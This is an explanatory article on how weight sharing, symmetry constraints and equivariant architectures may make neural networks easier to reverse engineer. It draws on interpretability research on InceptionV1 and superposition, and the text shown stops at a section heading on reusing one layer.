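# Weight sharing and other built-in constraints that make neural networks easier to reverse engineer

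## What weight sharing is and what it means to reverse engineer a network

Weight sharing forces several connections in an artificial neural network to have the same strength, so that training finds one number for all of them instead of one for each. Engineers adopted it mainly because it lets a network learn from less data. It may also help researchers work out how large trained networks arrive at their answers, which nobody fully understands, because a network with many repeated parts may be easier to analyze than one in which every part is unique. Researchers hope that several other restrictions a designer can place on a network in advance will help in the same way.

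### Weights, neurons and layers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of animal the photograph could show. The network consists of *layers* of *neurons*, and each neuron holds a single number, called its *activation*. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each number in the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through an *activation function*. A common choice, ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Without a function like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

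The weights usually start out random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them, example after example, toward values that give better answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the designer decides how a network learns but not what it learns.

To *reverse engineer* a network is to work out, from its weights and activations, the steps it follows to compute its output. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares this to reading a compiled computer program, which contains machine instructions but not the programmer's readable source code. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the variables. A reader learns very little from an instruction to add two variables without knowing that one is a price and the other a tax. Likewise, a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.7 between two neurons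 without knowing what each neuron represents.

### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. The best-studied examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in one of its early layers that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most to a curve at a different angle, and together they cover the full circle. A set of neurons like this, which detect transformed copies of one feature, is called a *feature family*. The evidence that these neurons detect curves is fairly strong. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle began. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their account of how the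 detection works, and the result behaved much like the original.

A *circuit* is a set of features or neurons, with the weights between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The curve detectors, for example, get most of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve, and when they prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron therefore fires when many short pieces of curve line up in the right places. An analyst can work this out from the weights, which makes it a small but complete example of reverse engineering.

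### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are hard to understand this way. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that these all share and found none; the neuron responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called *polysemantic neurons*, and they are especially common in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

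Why would training produce such a thing? The leading explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons. A toy case shows that the trick can work. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but the network needs to record three features: cat, car and boat. Treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and give each feature an arrow, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart:

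- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can test for a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow, which takes only a weighted sum. If the picture shows only a cat, the measurement is 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and boat. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which gives exactly the right answer. If the picture shows a cat and a car together, the point moves to (0.5, 0.87), and the measurement is 0.5 for each of them, half of what it should be. Researchers call this error "interference". The layer can represent an extra feature but makes mistakes when two features occur together, which is a good tradeoff if such pictures are rare. However, neither neuron now represents a single feature. The first goes up for cats and down for both cars and boats.

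Larger layers have far more room for superposition. A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The trade-off also improves as features get rarer, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies rare features as the best candidates for sharing neurons, while common ones may need cleaner directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis about why real neurons are polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that features might fail to line up with neurons simply by chance. Some direct evidence for it comes from InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars cleanly by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, even though the network already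 had a clean car neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small artificial networks also develop clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, much as real ones do, but treats the finer geometry seen in those small networks as a much less certain guide to large ones.

Superposition makes it hard to read weights in the way that worked for curves. When a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them takes part in 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings. As Olah and colleagues point out, nobody can consider the 25 individually. If the weight is large because whiskers are good evidence for a cat, the other 24 connections are side effects, which weights elsewhere in the layer may or may not cancel. The analyst can't tell from the weight alone which connection matters, and has to look at the other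 neurons over which the network has spread the same features. Those neurons have several meanings too.

### Symmetry, equivariance and invariance

Repetition also adds work for the analyst. A network that has to recognise a curve anywhere in a picture needs a curve detector for every position. If training sets each detector's weights separately, the analyst has to check every detector, because any of them might differ from the rest. Weight sharing makes the detectors identical from the start, so the analyst only has to check one. The designer still has to decide which weights to tie together, and usually uses symmetry as a guide.

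A *symmetry group* is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The four quarter-turn rotations of a square picture (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) are an example. Any two of them in succession amount to another one in the set, and each has a reverse that is also in the set. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, gives compact definitions of the two ways in which a function *f* can respect such a group. Write *g·x* for the result of applying a transformation *g* to an input *x*. Then:

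- *f* has *invariance* if *f*(*g·x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *g* in the group: transforming the input leaves the output unchanged.
- *f* has *equivariance* if *f*(*g·x*) = *g·f*(*x*) for every *g* in the group: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching, predictable way.

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its total energy, so the energy is invariant under rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule, so they are equivariant. *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos, 2017) treats invariance as a special case of equivariance in which the output stays the same when the input is transformed.

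An image classifier's final answer should be invariant, because a dog's position in the image doesn't change what it is. The inner layers work better if they are equivariant, because a layer that detects a dog's head by combining eyes and a snout needs their positions.

### A layer on a ring

The link between symmetry and tied weights is easiest to see in a very small layer. Four inputs, x₁ to x₄, are placed around a ring, so that x₄ is next to x₁, and four outputs, y₁ to y₄, are arranged in the same way. Every input connects to every output, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 weights. We require the layer to commute with shifts of the ring, meaning that moving all the inputs one place round and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then moving all the outputs one place round.

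Feed in a 1 at position 1 and zeros elsewhere. Output y₁ is then equal to the weight from x₁ to y₁; call it *a*. Next, move the 1 to position 2. The outputs have to be the same as before, moved on by one place, so y₂ must now equal *a*. But with the 1 at position 2, y₂ is simply the weight from x₂ to y₂. Those two weights must therefore be equal, and two more shifts bring in the weights from x₃ to y₃ and from x₄ to y₄. The same argument applies to the weights that lead one step round the ring (*b*), two steps (*c*) and three steps (*d*). The 16 weights fall into four groups of four, and only four numbers remain free:

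| | from x₁ | from x₂ | from x₃ | from x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to y₁** | a | d | c | b |
| **to y₂** | b | a | d | c |
| **to y₃** | c | b | a | d |
| **to y₄** | d | c | b | a |

Jespersen proves that on a ring of any length, a layer of weighted sums commutes with every shift exactly when each weight depends only on the distance between its two ends. This condition reduces the number of free weights on a ring of *N* positions from *N*² to *N*, and Chirkov and Lobanov (2026) use it to define a convolutional layer in *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers*. By the same reasoning, other symmetry groups tie the weights in other patterns. Sharing weights leaves fewer numbers to learn and explain, but the small layer above still performs 16 multiplications.

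Suppose training settles on *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and zero for the other two weights. Each output is then the input at that position minus the input one place back. With the inputs (0, 0, 5, 5), a dark stretch followed by a bright one, the outputs are (−5, 0, 5, 0), which become (0, 0, 5, 0) after ReLU. The layer marks where the bright stretch begins. If the inputs shift to (5, 0, 0, 5), the mark moves with them, giving (0, 0, 0, 5). An analyst who works out what one of these neurons does therefore understands all four. With 16 free weights, each neuron could be doing something different. The four outputs after ReLU add up to 5 in both cases. This sum is invariant to the shift, so it shows that a bright stretch begins somewhere but not where.

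ReLU did not break the symmetry because a shift only moves numbers to new places, so applying ReLU before or after the shift gives the same result. For some other transformations, the order matters. Navarro and Wilkinson (2026) show this in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* with a rotation that reverses the sign of both coordinates of a point. Rotating (1, −2) and then applying ReLU gives (0, 2), while applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, 0). A designer who wants equivariance through many layers therefore has to choose activation functions that suit the group of transformations.

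If we instead required invariance, meaning that shifting the inputs leaves every output unchanged, the weights would be more constrained. All four weights into a given output would have to be equal, so the output could only be a multiple of the sum of the inputs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the algebra of network architectures, does the same calculation for two pixels.

### Convolution

A *convolution* ties weights across positions in an image, just as the weights on the ring are tied across positions. It slides one small grid of weights over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The weight between two neurons therefore depends on their relative position, not on where they are in the image.

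An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so a layer with one neuron per pixel and no ties has 100 million weights. Requiring the layer to commute with shifts, with the edges of the image joined like the ends of the ring, leaves 10,000 distinct weights. Connecting each neuron to only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels leaves 25. As Jespersen notes, the tying follows from the symmetry, but the small patch is a further assumption that nearby pixels matter most. Real images have edges, and many networks skip positions or merge neighbouring ones between layers, so in practice the equivariance is only approximate.

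Weight sharing considerably reduces the work of reverse engineering a convolutional network, because researchers can treat all the shifted copies of a detector as one neuron. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that they had one neuron to study for each feature in InceptionV1 instead of tens of thousands of translated copies. They count this among the main reasons a systematic study of the network was feasible at all. Convolution does not share weights across rotations, however, so the curve detectors for different angles have separate weights, and researchers have to discover for themselves that these detectors belong together.

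### Other constraints and the measures of work

Weights can also be shared across a network's depth. If the same layer processes the data many times, the analyst has one layer to explain instead of many different ones. A designer can also change the activation function to favour features that sit on a single neuron, which should leave fewer polysemantic neurons to untangle. In a *weight-sparse network*, most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. The designer can also assign meanings to certain units before training, such as "has wings" or "has a beak", which is supposed to spare the analyst from having to work out what those units represent.

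Whether any of this makes a network easier to understand depends on how one measures the effort. Some researchers count the distinct parts that need an explanation, counting a family of rotated copies once. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, count the edges in a circuit, which are the nonzero weights a network needs for a given task, and they call this only a proxy. Elhage and colleagues gave human judges one to two minutes per neuron to find a plausible meaning, but later lost some confidence in this test. A fourth measure is the length of a mathematical proof about what the network does, on the theory that understanding a mechanism makes shorter proofs possible.

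### Before training or after

Designers have to impose these constraints before or during training, and most networks in use have few of them beyond the weight sharing that is standard for their type. They are *dense networks*, in which almost all weights are nonzero. The alternative to building in constraints is *post-hoc interpretation*, the analysis of a network that was trained without any constraint meant to make it understandable. One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers use it in the hope of undoing superposition.

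Researchers have long disagreed about whether to constrain a network before training, which can reduce accuracy or require more computing power, or to train an ordinary network and put the effort into analysing it afterwards. In 2020 Olah and colleagues left both options open, suggesting that one might "unfold" a finished network into clean features or train networks that have no polysemantic neurons to begin with. Two years later Elhage and colleagues leaned toward avoiding superposition during training, because their intuition was that this would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. But Gao and colleagues describe their own weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think them unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. Studying an easily read network that nobody deploys is of limited help in understanding the networks that people do deploy.

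## The case for building symmetry into the weights

The argument for tying more weights together grew out of work on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that shares weights only across positions in an image. Olah and colleagues showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (December 2020) that training had nevertheless given the network many rotated, scaled, flipped and recoloured copies of the same features, and that the weights between these copies had a matching symmetry. This symmetry had made the network much easier for them to understand. They reasoned that if symmetry helps that much when it forms on its own, designers might get more readable networks by building it in.

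### Families of copies in InceptionV1

The ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b show this symmetry. At any point of the image they produce ten numbers, one for each preferred angle. If the image turns about that point so that a curve moves from one detector's preferred angle to the next, the ten numbers stay roughly the same but move along by one place. This fits the definition of equivariance for a group of ten rotations, because turning the image reorders the neurons' activations. The fit is only approximate. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) plotted the neurons' responses all the way round the circle and found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help to fill these gaps.

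Some families of rotated detectors repeat after less than a full turn. A line turned by 180 degrees is the same line, so line detectors only have to cover half a circle, and detectors for hatched textures only a quarter. Circle detectors vary in size instead, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Neurons that respond to a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue come in several colour versions, and appear as deep as the seventh or eighth layer.

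Two kinds of variation can also interact. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and angle. Swapping the two colours has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180 degrees. Six hues and eight angles therefore give 48 combinations but only 24 different detectors.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror images more common. The network has separate detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, and for a person on either side of an animal, presumably because photographs show dogs facing both ways but seldom upside down. Olah and colleagues also include looser families, such as short-snouted and long-snouted versions of one dog head. These don't fit the mathematical definition well, since no simple operation on the image lengthens a snout, and some families are missing copies. Still,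 the researchers found at least some repetition of this kind in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images.

### Three circuits with symmetric weights

The weights repeat along with the neurons. How they repeat depends on whether the neurons at each end of a circuit are invariant (they respond the same way however the image is rotated) or belong to a family of rotated copies.

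An invariant-to-equivariant circuit builds the high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They take input from two combinations of neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to smooth areas, both regardless of direction. A detector for detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-detail combination on the left side of its grid and from the smooth-area combination on the right. The detector for the next angle has the same pattern of weights, rotated by the difference in angle, so the analyst needs to remember only one pattern and how to rotate it.

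An equivariant-to-invariant circuit does the opposite. One neuron responds to a green spot surrounded by purple, whichever way the image is turned, and gets its input from green-purple contrast detectors at many angles. Around the rim of such a spot, the change from green to purple always points outwards. The neuron's weights match this pattern, favouring green on the left and purple on the right at the right-hand edge, green below and purple above at the top edge, and so on round the rim. Olah and colleagues point out that the pattern is the same as in the high-low circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped. The network also builds circle detectors from curve detectors in this way at different scales, combining small curves into a small circle and large curves into a large one.

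In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the neurons at both ends come in copies, so the analyst has to look at how each connected pair relates. The simplest example connects two layers of hue detectors. A detector in the later layer gets positive weights from detectors of the same hue, negative weights from those of slightly different hues, and weights close to zero from those of very different hues. Since hues form a circle, this is the ring layer from the previous section, where each weight depends only on the distance between the two neurons it connects.

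Curves are a little more complicated because the pattern of weights in each grid rotates with the curve. With four early curve detectors and four later ones, each a quarter turn apart, there are 16 grids of weights. The grids connecting detectors at the same angle or at opposite angles have the signs described in the previous section. A circuit can also treat two symmetries differently. A detector for horizontal lines has positive weights from horizontal colour contrasts of every hue and negative weights from vertical ones, so its response depends on angle but not on hue.

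Olah and colleagues chose the hue and curve neurons as examples because their weights were clean. Other hue detectors respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complex weights. The examples are good evidence that symmetric circuits exist, but we can't use them to estimate what share of the network's weights follows such a simple rule.

### One explanation for many neurons

Olah and colleagues compare this repetition to *inlining*, in which a compiler copies a function's instructions into each place the program uses it. Someone reverse engineering the program then sees the same code many times but has to understand it only once. Similarly, an analyst who has worked out one curve detector knows most of what there is to know about the other nine.

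Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position in an image, so an analyst can study each feature once instead of once per position. Neuroscientists who study vision in animals don't have this shortcut. Olah and colleagues hope that the right equivariant architecture will cut the complexity of early vision by "another order of magnitude" and make it easy, rather than just possible, to understand.

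Elhage and colleagues gave a larger figure in 2022, writing that symmetries can simplify the circuits of vision models by as much as 50 times. This figure does not appear in the article on naturally occurring equivariance. It most likely comes from a companion article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which reverse engineers how InceptionV1 detects curves.

Ten curve detectors that feed ten others have 100 grids of weights between them. If, apart from rotation, each grid depends only on the difference in angle between the two detectors it connects, ten grids remain to be explained, a tenfold reduction. A 50-fold reduction would require a family of about 50 members, such as ten angles in each of five hues. It seems best to treat 50 as an upper limit for favourable circuits in early vision, and it isn't a measurement of how much faster anyone understood a whole network.

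Somebody has to find the families first, which offsets some of the saving. Olah and colleagues describe this as quite a lot of work, "poring through neurons". *Curve Detectors* reports that its authors expected to need a week for the curve family and spent months on it, although they understood the basics at first glance. The copies also aren't exact. One neuron may have slightly different connections or respond to an exception that the others ignore, and an analyst who assumes that all ten are the same will miss the difference.

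Building the symmetry in would solve both problems. The designer knows in advance which neurons form a family, and the copies are exact because they share the same weights. In the software comparison, the analyst would get a program that still defines the function once and calls it wherever it is used.

Convolution is a precedent for this step. The first layer of a fully connected network trained on images learns many Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges, at different positions, angles and sizes. Convolution built in the copies at different positions, so the network no longer had to learn each of them. The first layer of a convolutional network still contains filters that differ mainly in angle, size and hue. A 2011 paper with the subtitle "One Gabor to Rule Them All" addressed this with a model that shifted, rotated and scaled a single Gabor filter. Later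 designers extended the idea to deeper layers and other transformations.

### How a symmetry determines the ties

In the ring from the previous section, one symmetry ties together the weights of one small layer. The same reasoning works for any transformation that reorders neurons. Let *T* be such a transformation, for example a quarter turn, and let *T*(*a*) be the neuron that detects the transformed version of what neuron *a* detects. The layer is equivariant if reordering the inputs and then applying the weights gives the same result as applying the weights and then reordering the outputs. In matrix notation, *WP* = *QW*, where *W* holds the weights, *P* reorders the inputs and *Q* reorders the outputs.

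Now suppose that only neuron *a* is active, with an activation of 1. If we reorder first, the active input becomes *T*(*a*), and output *T*(*b*) receives the weight from *T*(*a*) to *T*(*b*). If we apply the weights first, output *b* receives the weight from *a* to *b*, and the reordering then carries this number to *T*(*b*). The two results have to be equal, so

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)).

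In an equivariant network, two connections must have the same weight whenever a transformation in the symmetry group turns one into the other, so a weight depends only on how the two neurons it connects are related. Olah and colleagues give this general rule and note that InceptionV1's symmetric circuits follow it at least approximately, though no designer imposed it.

Designers usually apply the rule through a *group convolution*. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, credits the networks that Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016 with extending convolution to arbitrary symmetry groups. In such a network, each neuron in a family carries a label *g*, the transformation that produces it from a reference copy. If *x*(*h*) is the activation of the input neuron with label *h*, the output neuron with label *g* computes

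*y*(*g*) = Σ *w*(*g*⁻¹*h*) *x*(*h*), summed over every *h* in the group.

The expression *g*⁻¹*h* means "undo *g* after doing *h*". It describes the relation between the two neurons, which stays the same when both are transformed in the same way. When the transformations are shifts, *g*⁻¹*h* is the difference between two positions, and the formula becomes an ordinary convolution.

This formula covers every symmetric linear layer whose activations carry group labels. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) reports a proof that equivariant linear maps must take the form of a type of group convolution, and *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) describes the same result as well known for layers with such labels. The formula also prevents mistakes. One member of Olah's team remembered many conversations in 2012 in which researchers got the ties between rotated and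 shifted features wrong on whiteboards.

### A count for quarter turns

To see how much the analyst gains, suppose a layer has two feature families as input and two as output, each with four members a quarter turn apart. That makes eight input neurons and eight output neurons, counting all the shifted copies of a neuron as one. Each input neuron connects to each output neuron through a 3-by-3 grid of weights, so the layer has 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 weights.

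Rotation ties these grids together in groups of four. For example, the grid from the first input family at 0 degrees to the first output family at 90 degrees might have 1s in the top row, 0s in the middle row and −1s in the bottom row. Turning it clockwise by 90 degrees gives the grid from the same input family at 90 degrees to the same output family at 180 degrees, which must therefore have 1s in the right-hand column and −1s in the left-hand column. Two more turns give the other two grids in the group. The network therefore has to learn only 16 of the 64 grids, or 16 × 9 = 144 weights.

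These 144 weights are the incoming weights of two output neurons, one from each family, with eight grids of nine weights per neuron. The other six output neurons use rotated copies of these weights, so an analyst has to describe only two neurons instead of eight.

The saving depends on the type of circuit. For a single neuron or a single family of four at each end, the numbers are:

| Input | Output | Weights without ties | Weights with ties |
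|---|---|---|---|
| invariant neuron | invariant neuron | 9 | 3 |
| invariant neuron | family of four | 36 | 9 |
| family of four | invariant neuron | 36 | 9 |
| family of four | family of four | 144 | 36 |

The 3 in the top row is the number of independent weights in the grid. If neither neuron depends on direction, the grid has to look the same after a quarter turn, so the four corners share one weight, the four squares between them share another, and the centre has its own.

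The first layer works slightly differently because an image's pixels have positions but no orientation labels. A *lifting convolution* adds the labels by applying every grid in each of its rotated versions. In an example from the software company Posit, a colour image with three channels goes into a layer with eight features, four orientations and 5-by-5 grids. The layer produces 8 × 4 = 32 activation maps from 8 × 3 × 25 = 600 grid weights, whereas 32 unrelated detectors would need 2,400. Later layers can use group convolutions, and the network can average over the four orientations, or take the largest value, when its output should stay the same if the image is rotated.

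These counts rely on quarter turns mapping a square grid exactly onto itself. A designer who wants 16 rotations needs turns of 22.5 degrees, which don't line up with the grid, so the designer has to estimate values between the grid points and the symmetry is only approximate.

### What sharing does for neurons with several meanings

A bigger worry is that the count assumes each neuron has one meaning. If a neuron responds to curves, whiskers and car fronts, its rotated copies respond to rotated versions of all three. The analyst has fewer neurons to study, but each is as hard to interpret as before. Gorton notes that researchers no longer favour analysing single neurons, because they now believe many features are in superposition. She had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find many curve detectors in InceptionV1 beyond the ten famous neurons.

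Built-in symmetry still helps when features are in superposition, because it applies to combinations of neurons as well as to single ones. Suppose an analyst finds a feature spread over five neurons, each with a certain strength. In an equivariant layer, rotating the image reorders the activations in a known way. Reordering the five strengths in the same way therefore gives a combination that detects the rotated feature exactly as well as the original combination detects the original feature. The analyst can derive the rotated versions this way instead of searching for each one.

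In a network without built-in symmetry, the analyst has to estimate how rotating an image changes the activations. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) did this in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, which adapts sparse autoencoders to images with rotational symmetry. A standard sparse autoencoder may need a separate dictionary entry for the same feature in every orientation. Theirs learns a single entry, along with a matrix that predicts how a quarter turn of the image changes the network's activations. They had to train this matrix because the networks they studied had no built-in rotational symmetry, and they point out that equivariant architectures come with exact expressions for this change. Having these expressions may be a more lasting advantage of built-in symmetry than having fewer neurons, since it doesn't depend on neurons having clear meanings.

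### Steerable networks

Every family so far has consisted of transformed copies of one neuron. Olah and colleagues call this a special case of the many ways a network can be equivariant. In *steerable networks*, for example, activations change predictably when the input is transformed, but the change can mix several neurons together instead of just reordering them.

Mirror images provide the simplest example. Suppose that neuron *L* detects dog heads that face left and neuron *R* detects those that face right. In InceptionV1, as Olah and colleagues found in *Zoom In*, the pathways for the two directions inhibit each other over several layers, and then feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way. A simplified step of this circuit might be:

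- *L*′ = *L* − 0.5*R*
- *R*′ = *R* − 0.5*L*

A designer can store the same information in two other neurons, the sum *S* = *L* + *R* and the difference *D* = *L* − *R*. Mirroring the image swaps *L* and *R*, so *S* stays the same and *D* changes sign. The step then becomes:

- *S*′ = 0.5*S*
- *D*′ = 1.5*D*

Each new neuron now depends on only one old neuron, so the step takes two multiplications instead of four. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) build whole networks from mirror-symmetric and mirror-antisymmetric features like these, which halves the number of operations in the linear layers. The method is related to the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies and turns convolution into simple multiplication.

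For rotations, a steerable network might use two neurons whose activations are the coordinates of an arrow. The arrow's length gives the strength of a curve, and its direction gives the curve's angle. A strong curve at 0 degrees is (1, 0), one at 90 degrees is (0, 1), and one at 30 degrees is (0.87, 0.5). So two neurons can cover every angle, while InceptionV1 uses ten neurons and leaves gaps. But two equally strong curves at opposite angles add up to (0, 0), the same as no curve, so the network needs more neurons to tell these cases apart.

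It isn't obvious whether such a network is easier or harder to read. Individual neurons are less informative, since a value of zero for *D* could mean that the picture contains no dog or two dogs facing in opposite directions. The activation function adds another difficulty. As the previous section showed, ReLU doesn't respect a transformation that reverses signs, so the designer has to use something else, such as a function that changes the length of an arrow but not its direction.

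An activation function that treats each pair of neurons as an arrow and acts only on the arrow's length removes one of the few reasons for features to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that a function like ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages features to align with neurons. When only linear operations surround a set of activations, one can rotate the whole space and compensate in the next layer's weights without changing the output, so the analyst has to discover the meaningful directions. A function that acts only on length has a similar effect within each pair, since no choice of axes for the pair is better than any other.

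However, the designer knows which neurons belong together and exactly how they transform. An analyst who prefers left and right detectors can recover them from *L* = (*S* + *D*)/2 and *R* = (*S* − *D*)/2, as long as the layer has one difference neuron for every sum neuron and she knows which ones to pair. So a steerable network is probably harder to read one neuron at a time, but weight sharing still helps an analyst who treats each group of neurons as a unit. This argument is based on how the layers work, and only an experiment could show which effect matters more in practice.

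### The network with 16 forced rotations

Olah and colleagues tested built-in rotation by training a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, the same set of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. Half of the neurons came in families of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. They wanted to know whether this network would learn the features they had found in InceptionV1 or entirely different ones.

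In the layer that corresponds to mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found counterparts of many of the large rotated families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors that combine several cues to find the edges of objects, "divot" detectors that respond to sharp curves sticking out, and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction. Their research relies heavily on judgement, so they worried about fooling themselves. They regard this result as a successful prediction, because it was far from certain in advance which features would form under different constraints.

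The constraint on the weights guaranteed 16 rotated copies of whatever the network learned, so predicting the copies is less impressive than predicting that they would detect curves and fur, which the constraint didn't determine. The curve and fur detectors support the view that InceptionV1's families reflect something about photographs and not just an accident of one training run.

The experiment gives much less support to the claim that such networks are easier to reverse engineer. Olah and colleagues compared features, but didn't trace the new network's circuits or report how long it took to understand them. They also call the network's accuracy "abysmal" and attribute this to having made no effort to tune it. Later results on accuracy make this explanation plausible, but a network that classifies photographs badly may lack the features that are hardest to explain. A fair test would have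 analysts try to reverse engineer both a well-tuned symmetric network and an ordinary one of similar accuracy.

A brief search turned up no later study that reverse engineers a network with designed symmetry of this kind. The closest, *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018), predates Olah's experiment. It used a network in which every first-layer filter had eight copies, 45 degrees apart, to predict how 6,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to natural images. Two brain cells that respond to the same pattern at different angles would seem unrelated in an ordinary model, but here the researchers could group them by pattern and ignore the angle. The paper also reports that many cells shared features that differ from the textbook Gabor filters, and that the model outperformed an ordinary convolutional network with the same number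 of feature maps. Weight sharing clearly made this analysis simpler, but the researchers were using the network to explain the mouse's brain, not how the network itself works.

Other work addresses the question only indirectly. *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure* (2022) presents a network with built-in rotational symmetry and shows some of its learned filters, but its experiments measure performance on standard image benchmarks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reverse engineers networks with symmetry, but those networks learned the symmetry without a built-in constraint.

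Researchers have found ways to get some of the benefit without redesigning the network. Gorton automated the search for families of features in InceptionV1. She trained a dictionary on the activations produced by 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images), so that each entry records how one feature responds to all of them. The entries fell into clusters that largely match the families earlier researchers had found by hand, and the clusters were more distinct than those from a standard sparse autoencoder. The method also detected each feature's symmetry, for example that a line looks the same after half a turn and a curve only after a full turn. Erdogan and Lucic's symmetric autoencoder found features that were more useful for classifying galaxies and blood cells than those from standard autoencoders, although it was usually worse at reproducing the network's activations.

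These results weaken one part of the case for built-in symmetry. In 2020 the main drawback of natural families was the work of finding them, and a program can now do some of that work. The other part still holds, because the copies in an ordinary network are still inexact and only a constraint on the weights can guarantee that they are the same.

### Beyond early vision

The case is strongest for the first few layers of a vision network, where Olah and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of features vary by rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. Rotated copies become less common in deeper layers, so forcing them on every layer would produce many detectors of little use, such as ones for upside-down dogs. An analyst could ignore these, but they would take up room that the network could use for other features. Olah and colleagues suggest using the families that form naturally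 to guide which symmetries to build into each layer. Going by InceptionV1, that might mean rotation and hue in the early layers and left-right mirroring in later ones.

Even this would leave out the looser families, because a group convolution needs transformations that can be combined and undone, and whose effect on the input is known. For example, nobody can write down the operation on pixels that turns a short-snouted dog into a long-snouted one.

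The same difficulty is much greater for language. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons in their language models that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but not to the English verb. Many neurons in the early layers fit the description "token X in language Y", where a token is a word or piece of a word. They say that one might think of these neurons as a family that varies by token and by language, and that this could possibly lead to "an abstract kind of equivariance" in language models. They had noticed this pattern but hadn't investigated it in detail.

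If such families turned out to be regular, analysts could have far less to describe. An analyst might describe 10,000 neurons, one for each of a thousand tokens in each of ten languages, by listing the tokens, the languages and one rule for combining them. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) calls feature families one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models, and compares them to the structure that makes a database with many entries understandable. He also writes that superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models than in vision models, and describes the essay's ideas as extremely speculative.

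Finding such a family wouldn't show a designer how to tie a network's weights. Rotating an image moves every pixel to a known place, but no comparable operation turns "die" in German text into "die" in Dutch text, keeping the word and changing everything around it. Translation doesn't do this, because the German article "die" usually becomes "de" or "het" in Dutch, and translating back doesn't always restore the original sentence. A designer would first have to find an operation on text that corresponds to rotation, and Elhage and colleagues don't propose one.

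## Using the same layer many times

Designers can share a language model's weights by using the same ones in every layer. This works even though language has no symmetry like rotation, because it only requires each layer's output to have the same format as its input. Transformers already meet this requirement, since each layer takes in a list of vectors, one per token, and returns a list of the same size.

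### One layer in place of twelve

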